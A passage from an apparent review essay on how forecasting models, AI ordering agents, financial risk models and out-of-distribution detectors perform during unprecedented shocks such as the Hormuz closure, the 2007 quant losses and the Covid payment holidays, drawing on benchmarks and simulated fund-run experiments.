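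Higher prices also helped redirect oil. Brooks (2026), in *Requiem for $200 Oil*, notes that South Korea replaced lost Saudi oil with Canadian oil by paying more for it, so its total imports barely fell. Software may have helped firms arrange such swaps faster. Occhino reports that traders now track and reroute tankers in real time, and that physical inventories affect prices less as a result. This is the best support for Konrad's idea, but tracking a tanker doesn't require AI, and rerouting it helps only if someone has oil to sell. A better test would compare shipping companies that used AI for routing with similar companies that didn't, over the same weeks.

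Whether the expected catastrophe was avoided also depends on the region. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the poorest consumers in Africa and Asia suffered most, and fuel prices in Nigeria reportedly rose by nearly 50%.

One forecast of the oil price, based on a simple economic relation, did well. The price elasticity of demand measures how much less people buy when the price rises. If a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by 1%, then a loss of 8% of supply should raise the price by about 80%. In March, Brooks used the middle of the published estimates of this elasticity to calculate that the closure could raise the price by at most 80%, to about $125 a barrel. Oil never stayed above that level. Although the closure was unprecedented, the way buyers respond to prices had apparently not changed much. However, this is Brooks's assessment of his own forecast, and its accuracy may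 have been partly luck, since the released stocks and China's restraint also held the price down.

Many firms have responded by holding more stock. The Swiss packaging maker SIG increased its inventory by about €80 million in the first half of 2026, partly on purpose. In an August survey by the standards body BSI, 81% of supply chain professionals said their businesses were building up stock or about to, Occhino reports. Extra stock protects a firm without a forecast of the next shock, but it costs money to hold. It can also start a bullwhip effect, because orders to suppliers rise above what customers are using and later fall when firms run their stocks down. SIG's finance chief said in July that the company might run down its stock by the end of the year.

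The cushions can also be attacked. *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare* (Brooks, 2026) describes how a September attack on the East-West pipeline, one of the routes around the strait, sent oil prices up sharply, though the panic was subsiding within a week or so.

### How a foundation model forecasts a new series

Until recently, companies fitted a separate forecasting model to each dataset. Developers instead train a time-series foundation model once on a large collection of series, including artificial ones, and it then forecasts a new series without retraining. It takes the recent history of the new series as input, much as a language model takes a prompt.

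*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes one such family of models in detail. The model first puts each series on a standard scale, so that it can handle both packs of toilet paper and megawatts of electricity. To do this, it subtracts the average so far and divides by the standard deviation so far. In the toilet paper example, demand of 100 becomes 0, 140 becomes about 2 and 200 becomes about 5. The model then applies a formula that compresses extreme values, which turns the 2 into about 1.4 and the 5 into about 2.3.

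The model then cuts the history into blocks of 32 time steps and calculates how much weight to give each earlier block. It does the same across related series, such as temperatures or planned promotions. It outputs a set of quantiles for each future step. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the level that demand should stay below nine times in ten. Finally, it reverses the scaling to convert the quantiles back into packs or megawatts.

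AI forecasting works well in many ordinary settings. Over 29 months of hourly electricity prices in Texas, two t0 models had an average error 38% lower than a forecast that reused earlier prices. But that average does not show how the models did during disruptions.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series. Just before a lockdown, the toilet paper series looks ordinary, so the model forecasts about 100 packs. Scaling does not correct the forecast, because it uses only past values. As Meyer and colleagues explain, the model itself has to predict any later change in level.

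After the first week at 200, the model bases its forecast on the many spikes in its training data, some of which faded and some of which lasted. If 70% of similar spikes fell back to the old level and 30% stayed up, the median forecast should be 100 and the 90% quantile 200. A store gets a useful warning that demand may stay high only if it looks at the whole range, not just the median. But the 30% comes from the training data, and nothing in the sales figures shows how long this lockdown will last.

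Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a review for econometricians, that letting a forecast depend flexibly on recent history does not specify how the underlying process changes. They suggest combining such models with methods that detect breaks and update the model, which raises the separate question of how fast to update.

Some models in the t0 family can also use inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays or promotions. Using these inputs raised one model's skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 benchmark tasks that included them. But like the shop's lockdown column, such an input doesn't help a model forecast the first event of its kind.

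### What the tests change and what they leave alone

Researchers have tested these models in three ways that might seem to show how they handle the unprecedented.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared two models on two years of daily electricity consumption data from a single home, data that no foundation model had seen. They further trained Google's TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, on this data. The other model, SAMFormer, has 49,500 parameters and was trained only on this data. SAMFormer had an average error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for TimesFM. They conclude that a small dedicated model can be the better choice.

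The result is weaker than it looks because another foundation model, TiReX, had an error of 3.78 in the paper's own tests of models without extra training, with the same lengths of history and forecast. That is better than either of the headline results, unless the two comparisons used different test days. The experiment also covered only one home, which is very little evidence. Although the household was new to the models, nothing in the experiment deliberately changed how it used electricity.

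*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) is a much broader comparison, with 8,100 runs. It tested six foundation models against four older methods on 30 datasets, with the older methods trained on 2% to 100% of the available history. On 16 datasets, a foundation model without extra training outperformed the older methods no matter how much history they were trained on. On six others, including exchange rates and a set of US economic indicators, an older method overtook it with at most 5% of the history. On the remaining eight, an older method needed at least 20% to catch up. Extra training rarely helped the foundation models, and on short series it increased their errors by up to 52%.

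These results are useful to a company with a new product and little sales history. They provide little evidence about shocks, because the test data are the last fifth of each series. Some of those periods may contain a break, but nobody chose them for that reason. Where a dataset had many series, Jerome and Simon also averaged them into one, which smooths out shocks that hit only a few.

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) creates unfamiliar conditions using simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and adds known relations between inputs and the quantity to forecast. Each of its 37,665 tasks gives the model a history in which events moved the inputs away from their usual values, along with the input values for one future event. That event repeats a past one in "Replay" tasks and pushes the inputs beyond anything in the history in "Novel" tasks.

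The skill score is the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. If that simple forecast is off by 10 units, a skill of 50% means an error of 5, and a negative skill means an error above 10. Every model scored much lower on Novel tasks (−7% to 50%) than on Replay tasks (48% to 85%). Linear regression dropped the most, from 49% to −7%. Many relationships in the benchmark are curved or have kinks, which a straight line cannot fit.

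Across both kinds of task, language models given the numbers as text had the highest skill. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, compared with 61–65% for the best time-series foundation models. On Novel tasks, skill was higher when the history included more past events and lower when several inputs changed at once.

| Test | What is new to the model | Does the relation between inputs and outcomes change? |
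|---|---|---|
| Karaouli and colleagues | A series from an unfamiliar source | Not by design |
| Jerome and Simon | A later stretch of the same series | Not by design |
| Ashok and colleagues | Input values beyond the history | No, it stays fixed |

Only the third is a controlled test of novelty, and it tests only one kind, similar to a tariff that rises to a new height while buyers respond to prices as before. Within the benchmark's range, each relation also moves the outcome in only one direction. A lockdown or a rush to beat a tariff changes the relation itself, so the drop from Replay to Novel probably understates the difficulty of such events. Researchers could test this with the same simulators by changing a relation partway through and giving the model no earlier example of the change.

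### AI agents that place the orders

Some researchers have gone beyond forecasting and let language models decide how much to order. Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles in the Beer Game to an AI agent and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The best set-up used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with tuned instructions, shared data and limits on orders. Its average costs over 30 games were up to 80% lower than those of the student teams.

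The agents were less reliable than their average results suggest. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the agents' orders varied between repeated games with identical customer demand. The variation was larger for firms further from the customer, and it grew over time as early differences changed every firm's stocks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking a model several times and combining its answers did not eliminate it. A fixed budget helped by blocking the very large orders that agents sometimes placed when they ran out of stock. Further training on simulated supply chains helped more.

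In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods, with customer demand of about 12 units per period. In half the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock in period 5 and stopped its production for three periods. All the agents received news of the fire. Amar tested three small language models and two fixed rules. One rule passes on exactly the order it receives, and the other is a textbook method that tops up stock to a target.

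The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The supplier's figures use the amount it chose to produce instead of orders.

| Who decides | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Top up to a target | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
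| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

Much of the variation came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39–60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game has no delivery fee that would make this worthwhile. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4. A retailer that alternates between ordering 0 and 24 has an order variance of 144, which gives a ratio of 36.

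Amar's repeat runs undermine the table's apparent evidence that the fire made the AI agents much more erratic. With the same model, the same demand and the same fire, the ratio for Luna's supplier was 8.0 in one game and 134.2 when Amar ran it again. In one round of games, the fire appeared to multiply the variation at Luna's factory by about six, and in the other it made almost no difference. Each figure in the table is an average of only three games. However, DeepSeek consistently amplified demand more than the textbook rule did at every stage, with or without the fire.

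The fire had little effect on customers. The retailer met at least 94% of demand in every game with AI agents, and all of it under the rule of passing on each order. Each company started with 24 units, about two periods of demand, and this stock softened the shock, as it did when Hormuz closed. Steady demand also helped the rule. A surge in demand would test it harder, since new orders take about three periods to arrive.

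AI agents may still place steadier orders than people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of identical AI agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's did in earlier experiments. However, these agents knew the pattern of customer demand, which a firm would not know in a new kind of crisis.

Another approach is to have a language model design an ordering rule that ordinary software then applies. *SabreAgent* (2026) does this for products whose sales are lost when stock runs out, including when shipments may never arrive. It scored 0.631 on a benchmark where the best of ten earlier methods scored 0.538. Nine of those ten used a language model in every period. Software that applies a fixed rule can give the same order whenever the situation is the same, which would avoid the erratic reruns that Amar found. But the rule will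 cope with a shock only if it allows for one, as robust ordering rules aim to do.

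## Financial models in a crisis

Financial markets generate terabytes of data every day, but almost all of it describes ordinary conditions. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts the frequency of financial crises at one in 43 years. If each year independently has a 1-in-43 chance of a crisis, a 20-year sample has a 62% chance of containing none, because (42/43)²⁰ ≈ 0.62. The chance that it contains at least two, the minimum needed to train a model on one crisis and test it on another, is about 8%.

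Pooling records from many countries provides limited help, because the 2008 crisis struck dozens of countries at once, and their records are closer to one example than to dozens. The data is also biased, because it leaves out crises that were prevented. Crises share some ingredients, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash, but Danielsson argues that each must be new in its details, because otherwise someone would presumably have prevented it. The crises on record are therefore the ones that existing methods missed. As a result, AI is least reliable for the decisions that matter most, which Danielsson calls "wrong way risk".

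### The losses of August 2007

The clearest early failure involved hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares. These models were much simpler than today's neural networks but, like them, relied on patterns in past data, in this case prices. Many of the funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others of equal total value, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

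In the second week of August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds suffered the worst losses in their history. Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, so it makes money when those price moves reverse.

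| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, although its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of only 0.52%. By Friday evening it had regained most of the loss and was down 0.43% for the week.

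Real funds did worse than the simulated strategy, partly because they traded with borrowed money. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month at between 5% and 30%. The simulated strategy's average return had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs, and Khandani and Lo infer that funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that borrowed enough to quadruple every gain and loss would have lost about 27% of its capital by Thursday evening. If it then halved its positions for safety, it would have regained about 12% on Friday instead of 24%. Many funds cut their positions that week and missed part of the rebound.

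Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds quickly sold their holdings, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. To explain the effect on other funds, they imagine several funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if one fund abandons it quickly, that fund's trades push the odd shares down and the even shares up, and every other fund that follows the rule loses money. Each fund's loss depends on how much its holdings overlap with the seller's.

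In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to time the main sell-off. It seems to have begun when the market opened on Monday and lasted until 1 p.m. From Wednesday, firms that normally profit by standing ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn capital, which left fewer buyers. The losses are well documented, but the explanation for them is an inference from simulations. Friday's rebound supports this account, since prices would have had little reason to recover if the patterns behind the strategies had permanently disappeared.

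The models failed more clearly at estimating risk than at choosing shares. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation calculated from ordinary times was a poor guide because past price movements could not show what would happen if many funds with similar holdings sold at once.

A backtest that included the crisis of 1998 would still have made the strategy look safe in a crisis. In August of that year, Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made ruinous losses, but the simulated strategy's worst daily loss that month was 1.62%. By 2007, investors had far more money in similar strategies.

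### Credit models and payment holidays

The pandemic also tested the models banks use to estimate how many borrowers will default. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about their machine-learning models, and over a third reported that the pandemic had harmed performance, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* reports that the results cover 26 banks, which hold about 88% of UK bank assets. The share of banks reporting harm doesn't measure how large the models' errors were, and it dates from a time when government support was still hiding many of the pandemic's effects on borrowers.

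That support caused an unusual error in credit models. In earlier recessions, people lost their jobs and income, then fell behind on their loans. A model trained on those recessions might estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment adds half a point to the default rate. If unemployment then jumps from 4% to 14%, the model predicts that the default rate will rise by five points.

In 2020 governments broke this chain in two places. Wage subsidies and stimulus payments replaced much of the lost income, and payment holidays, which in Britain could last up to six months, let borrowers stop paying without falling into arrears. The Independent reported from credit-agency data that no payments were being made on 18% of mortgages in June 2020, compared with just over 4% normally. The expected wave of defaults did not come. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) describes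 how the jump in unemployment also led models in the United States to predict many more defaults than occurred. The largest banks set aside $252.1 billion for bad loans in the second quarter of 2020 and later revised the figure down, according to *Strange new world of Covid economics upends loan-loss models*.

This was concept shift, because high unemployment no longer went with high defaults. Payment holidays also changed what the new data meant. BusinessLIVE's *British banks comb the web for clues on clients' financial health* (2020) reported that some customers who were not in difficulty took a holiday to pay off more expensive debts such as credit cards. At Lloyds, they peaked at 23% of the mortgage book, and 83% of those borrowers had resumed paying by October 2020, according to GlobalCapital's *Could mortgage holidays return after Covid crisis ends?*.

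If a bank retrains its model on these records, coding payment holidays as missed payments would label many sound borrowers as distressed, while coding them as normal payments would hide the people who could not have paid. Either way, the model may also learn that mass unemployment causes few defaults, and so dangerously underestimate risk in a recession without support.

Overestimating losses is safer for a bank than underestimating them, as many banks did before 2008. But a bank that expects defaults may refuse loans to firms that would have repaid them. In *Modeling credit risk in the presence of central bank and government intervention*, Engelmann concludes that models based only on past series cannot correct such overestimates, and suggests including government intervention explicitly in the credit model. This would help a bank once it knew what a government had decided. At the start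 of a new crisis, the bank would also have to forecast that decision, or adjust the model's output by hand with an overlay.

### When people react to forecasts

Governments supported borrowers in 2020 partly because they expected mass defaults otherwise. The forecasts may therefore have been reasonable predictions of what would have happened without that support.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a general version of this problem, now called the Lucas critique. Relations in economic data reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. When a policy changes, people change their plans, so an old relation may be a poor guide to the new policy's effects. For example, in a town where homeowners near the river keep sandbags ready, past records will show that their houses rarely flood. If the council announces that it will pay for all flood damage, some owners will stop keeping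 sandbags, and the old records will understate the damage from the next flood.

Danielsson applies the argument to neural networks. To predict a policy's effect, a network would need training examples of governments trying that policy. Few such examples exist for crises, and banks, investors and the authorities don't reveal how they will react to severe stress until it happens.

Forced selling is one reaction that barely appears in data from calm periods. Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own capital and 80 of borrowed money, and its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its capital. If prices fall by 4%, the shares are worth 96 and the capital is 16, so the fund may hold only 80 of shares. It must sell 16, a sixth of what it owns. If many funds hold the same shares and have similar loans, their sales push prices down again and force more selling.

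A 4% fall in prices would attract bargain hunters in a calm market, but in a crisis it can force investors who have borrowed money to sell. A model trained on data from calm markets would learn that falls tend to reverse, so it would predict a recovery just as the forced selling began. The model's input is the same in both cases unless it includes data on how much investors have borrowed, which firms often don't disclose.

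### Many firms, one model

An error is more dangerous when many firms make it. Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 5% chance of failing in a given shock. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the banks instead use copies of one model that always fail together, the chance is 5%.

The average number of failures per shock is 0.5 whether the ten banks share a model or use independent ones. Independent models make it more likely that at least one bank will fail (40% instead of 5%). But when only one bank fails, the other nine can buy its assets and lend to its customers, whereas no bank is left to do this when all ten fail.

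Different models can still fail together if they depend on the same data. If ten different models all take prices from one supplier, and a corrupt feed would make each of them fail, the chance that all ten fail together is at least the chance of a corrupt feed. Using different models also doesn't help much if they learn from the same history, as the shared errors of the AI weather models showed.

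*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole. It notes that the four largest providers of financial risk-management systems have more than half the market. Standard stress tests track what banks owe one another, so they don't capture the risk that a flaw in one supplier's model will affect many banks at once. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused this type of failure in ordinary software when it disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, but no AI model's error has yet brought down several banks.

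Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven existing features of AI that could increase systemic risk. One is that AI is "history-constrained", their term for its unreliability outside its training data. A generative model may describe an event absent from the record, but it can't reliably estimate the event's probability. Firms may therefore take too much risk, and because they rely on similar data, they may all take the same risk.

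Their account also explains how a panic could start before anything has gone wrong. Suppose ten banks have estimated from the same 20 years of data that a certain type of bond could lose at most 10% of its value, and have borrowed accordingly. New research then shows that a loss of 30% is plausible. No bond has defaulted, but all ten banks now want to hold fewer of these bonds, and their sales cause the fall that the research described. If the banks had started with different estimates, some would already have been cautious and could have bought the bonds.

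"History-constrained" ranks ninth of the eleven features on the list, but the ranking mostly reflects how many sources of systemic risk each feature affects. The authors do not try to measure how severe the effects are, and they call the list speculative and incomplete. They also expect some benefit from AI, because it may help institutions explore scenarios that have never happened.

AI could also harm the financial system through companies outside it. Cecchetti and colleagues mention that the high share prices of AI companies could fall sharply, which would hurt investors whatever models they used. The European Central Bank's assessment of November 2026, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, also covers both finance and the wider economy.

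### Calmer markets with worse crises

When prices start to fall, a bank can sell or hold on. If the shock is small, holding on, or even buying, is usually more profitable. If the shock is going to become a crisis, the bank needs to sell before the others do, because the first sellers get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. The right choice depends on what everyone else does, so each bank has to predict what the others will do.

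Danielsson argues that AI would strengthen both the stabilizing and the destabilizing responses to a shock. AI systems would buy and steady the market if they classified a shock as minor. If they predicted a crisis, they would sell, call in loans and withdraw funding at once, and a crisis that might have taken days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This implies lower everyday volatility but fatter tails, meaning that extreme moves become more likely than a normal distribution would suggest.

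A market with rare, very large moves could look safe on the usual measures. Suppose one market moves by 1% every day, up or down, and another moves by 0.5% on 999 days out of 1,000 and by 20% on the remaining day. The standard deviation is 1% in the first market and about 0.8% in the second, so the second appears calmer. There is also a 78% chance that a year of 250 trading days will include no 20% move, in which case the measured volatility for that year would be 0.5%.

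In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model and find that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In their model, AI's speed, ability to process information and reliance on common data amplify existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash. The finding depends on the model's assumptions about how AI systems behave and has yet to be tested in a real crisis.

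Evidence from real markets is limited to short episodes. High-speed automated trading has contributed to flash crashes, including one in US stock futures on May 6, 2010. Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices recovered quickly after these crashes and few institutions suffered. They worry that faster reactions elsewhere in the financial system could spread the damage from a future crash. This is plausible but still conjecture.

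### A simulated run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests how AI investors behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In the paper's game, 50 investors each own one share of a fund. Thirty of them can redeem their share now for a certain payment of 1, or stay invested and be paid later. The other 20 always stay invested.

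Redemptions hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets quickly at a poor price. To pay out 1, it must sell assets worth 1.25. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and ranged from 0.4 to 1 in the experiments. When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if no one else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor earns more by staying if most of the others stay, and by redeeming if most of them redeem.

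Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between these values, either all 30 redeeming or all 30 staying is a stable outcome in theory. A run in this range is a panic, because everyone would have been better off staying.

Anand and colleagues compared two types of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a running score for each action at each level of θ. After every round, it updates the score of the action it took:

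new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff received

The model usually takes the action with the higher score, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. It explores less often over the 500,000 rounds of training.

The second type was DeepSeek's language model R1. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy with the same instructions, which included the payoff formula. The copies had no practice rounds and had to decide by reasoning.

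| Version of the game | What theory predicts | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is known | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, either outcome in between | All switch together from redeeming to staying at about 0.56 | Follows theory at both ends, splits in between |
| θ is known, and the fund may default | No change | Far more redemptions, even above 0.77 | Almost no change |
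| Each investor receives a noisy private estimate of θ | Investors redeem if their estimate is below a threshold | Close to theory with precise estimates, too many redemptions with noisier ones | Close to theory |

In the version with default, investors who stay in the fund get paid with probability θ and get nothing otherwise. The average payoff is unchanged, so an investor who cares only about the average should act as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often.

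For example, suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone is staying. The payoff is 2 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.6, above the payment of 1 for redeeming. If the score for staying starts at 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94. The chance of this in any five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for it to happen. The algorithm then starts redeeming, and it learns about staying only when it explores, which it does less and less. Each investor that leaves also lowers the payoff for those who stay, so the others' scores for staying fall too.

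Psychologists and management researchers call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid cold ones. Anand and colleagues found that slower learning only delayed the run, and that making defaults less costly worked better. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return held constant, the algorithms stopped redeeming above 0.77 within the training period.

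These algorithms overreacted to bad outcomes they had experienced, whereas the usual problem with rare events is that a model trained without crisis data underestimates the danger. Adding crises to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, because those also depend on how the algorithm weighs the crises.

### Identical models that disagreed

The language model handled the risk of default well because it calculated average payoffs. In its reasoning text, it also gave almost exactly the right number of redemptions at which staying would stop being worthwhile, such as 20 when θ is 0.6. In the middle range, though, copies with identical instructions made different assumptions about the other investors. Some assumed that everyone would settle on the best outcome for all. Others redeemed because they treated the two choices as equally likely or prepared for the worst case. This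 caused a partial run, which theory doesn't predict and whose size was hard to foresee.

So copies of one model do not always act alike, which complicates the example of the ten banks. But every copy in this version of the game received the true value of θ, and the copies differed only in their assumptions about one another. In a real crisis, a shared model might misestimate the fund's strength, and all the copies could then make the same mistake.

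*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of experimental market where people have often produced bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value, and their final portfolios were more alike than people's. Steady prices are welcome, but if traders all follow similar strategies, there may be few buyers when those strategies fail.

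In *Ex Machina*, giving the language models private estimates of θ made their assumptions more alike. Every copy reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, and several identified the problem as a "global game", a standard topic in economic theory. This is good evidence that the model can apply known theory, but weaker evidence about an unprecedented crisis, which no textbook would have described. In one test, Anand and colleagues removed the financial story from the instructions. Fewer copies redeemed, but they still failed to coordinate. The researchers ran this test only on the version without private estimates.

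The Q-learning results should also be interpreted with caution, because the algorithms began with no knowledge of finance and a trading firm would probably limit what such a system could do. In a summary of their work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The estimate doesn't show how much of this trading uses algorithms that learn by trial and error, or whether they would react to losses in the same way. Regulators mostly lack this information. *Ex Machina* recommends that they collect it, and also recommends trading halts and other safeguards that work regardless of which type of AI investors use.

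### Using AI to predict crises

Crises are so rare that regulators would find them hard to predict even with a good AI model. Suppose a model warns of 90% of crises in advance and gives a false alarm in 5% of calm years. At Danielsson's rate, 430 years of records from various countries would contain about 10 crises and 420 calm years. The model would give 9 correct warnings and 21 false ones, so 70% of its warnings would be wrong. Ten crises would also be too few to confirm that the model catches 90% of them.

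Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale tried an easier task, predicting how investors trade. They built a graph transformer, a neural network that learns from links, in this case between investors and the assets they hold. They trained it on 14 years of data ending in 2019. The model accurately predicted trading behaviour during the market crash of early 2020, according to *AI could spot the next financial crisis* (2026), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

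This is encouraging because the crash had a new cause and the model had no data from the pandemic. Investors' responses to falling prices may have changed much less than shoppers' behaviour did. For example, a fund that must raise cash may sell the same sort of asset whether a virus or a bank failure caused the trouble. But the result concerns who trades what during a crash, and doesn't show that the model could have predicted the crash itself. The training data also probably included the 2008 crisis.

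A regulator could still use such forecasts to find weak points, such as a bond that many funds would have to sell at the same time. To decide what to do about them, the regulator would need to know how investors would respond to its actions, which is the problem raised by the Lucas critique. Coppola warns that banks might buy more of a vulnerable asset if they expected the model's warning to trigger a rescue. Other investors might move their risks to parts of the financial system that the regulator can't see. Coppola and Clayton therefore recommend combining the predictive model with economic theory about the effects of intervention. Once investors know that a regulator relies on a model, the model's past accuracy is weaker evidence that it will work in the next crisis.

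## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and stating uncertainty

A model that cannot forecast a crisis would still be safer to use if it warned users when its forecasts became unreliable. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to provide that warning by flagging inputs that look unlike the training data. Conformal prediction instead puts an interval around each forecast, with a width based on the model's past errors.

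### Three ways to score an input

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence in its top answer. An image classifier calculates a score for each class it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photo a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the standard conversion makes the probability of a cat e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%. The detector flags an image as unfamiliar when the highest probability is below a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

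A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs gives the two labels probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves none for "neither". If a photo of a plane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. Across 14 image models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Confidence can also be low for a familiar image, such as a photo that contains both a cat and a dog.

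Another detector measures distance from the training data. The second-to-last layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. The detector finds the average features of each class and how much images usually vary around them. It then measures how far a new image is from the nearest average, relative to the usual variation in each direction. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a gap of 5 is unusual only for the first.

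Distance-based detection fails when the network has discarded the information that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The distance detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

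The third approach is to train several copies of a model from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. The copies tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. If one copy of the shop's model predicts no demand at a price of 12 and another predicts 40 units, the disagreement is a sign that the predictions may be unreliable. But five straight-line models would all predict about −20 units, so comparing them would not reveal the error. AI weather ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities of record heat, yet the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms all predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a related Bayesian method, adding more familiar training data reduced the model's uncertainty about its parameters and made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

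Li and colleagues conclude that confidence and distance detectors measure the wrong things. Confidence detectors measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and distance detectors measure how unusual an input's features are, but neither measurement is evidence that the input came from somewhere new. The usual remedies helped only in part. Training a model to be unsure about sample outliers cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that it should still have recognised. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to that class's training examples.

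### What a detector can learn from familiar data

These failures may partly reflect a limit on what any algorithm can learn. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) showed that no single algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data in every possible situation. Detection is learnable for a given set of situations if one algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets ever closer to the best available rule in each situation as the amount of training data grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

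Unfamiliar conditions are hard to detect when they produce the same inputs as familiar ones. Suppose a shop uses an algorithm to flag unusual days from prices alone. In one possible future, most days with a price of 5 are ordinary, so the best rule doesn't flag them. In another, most fall during a lockdown, so the best rule flags them. The shop's training data are the same in both cases, so any such algorithm must do badly in one of them.

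Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because the familiar data may not show where the boundary between them lies. Fang and colleagues proved that detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough training set would then include every familiar input, so any other input would be unfamiliar. Digital inputs are finite in number, but there are far too many for a real training set to cover.

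The conditions are easier to meet when the possibilities are limited, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learning, but some cases remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different settings, and a comparison in *SABRE* (2026) supports this. Detectors based on confidence or on matching known concepts did best on natural photographs but fell to about chance or below on images of tissue. Detectors that estimate how dense the training data are around an input still worked on the tissue images.

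### Why benchmark scores can mislead

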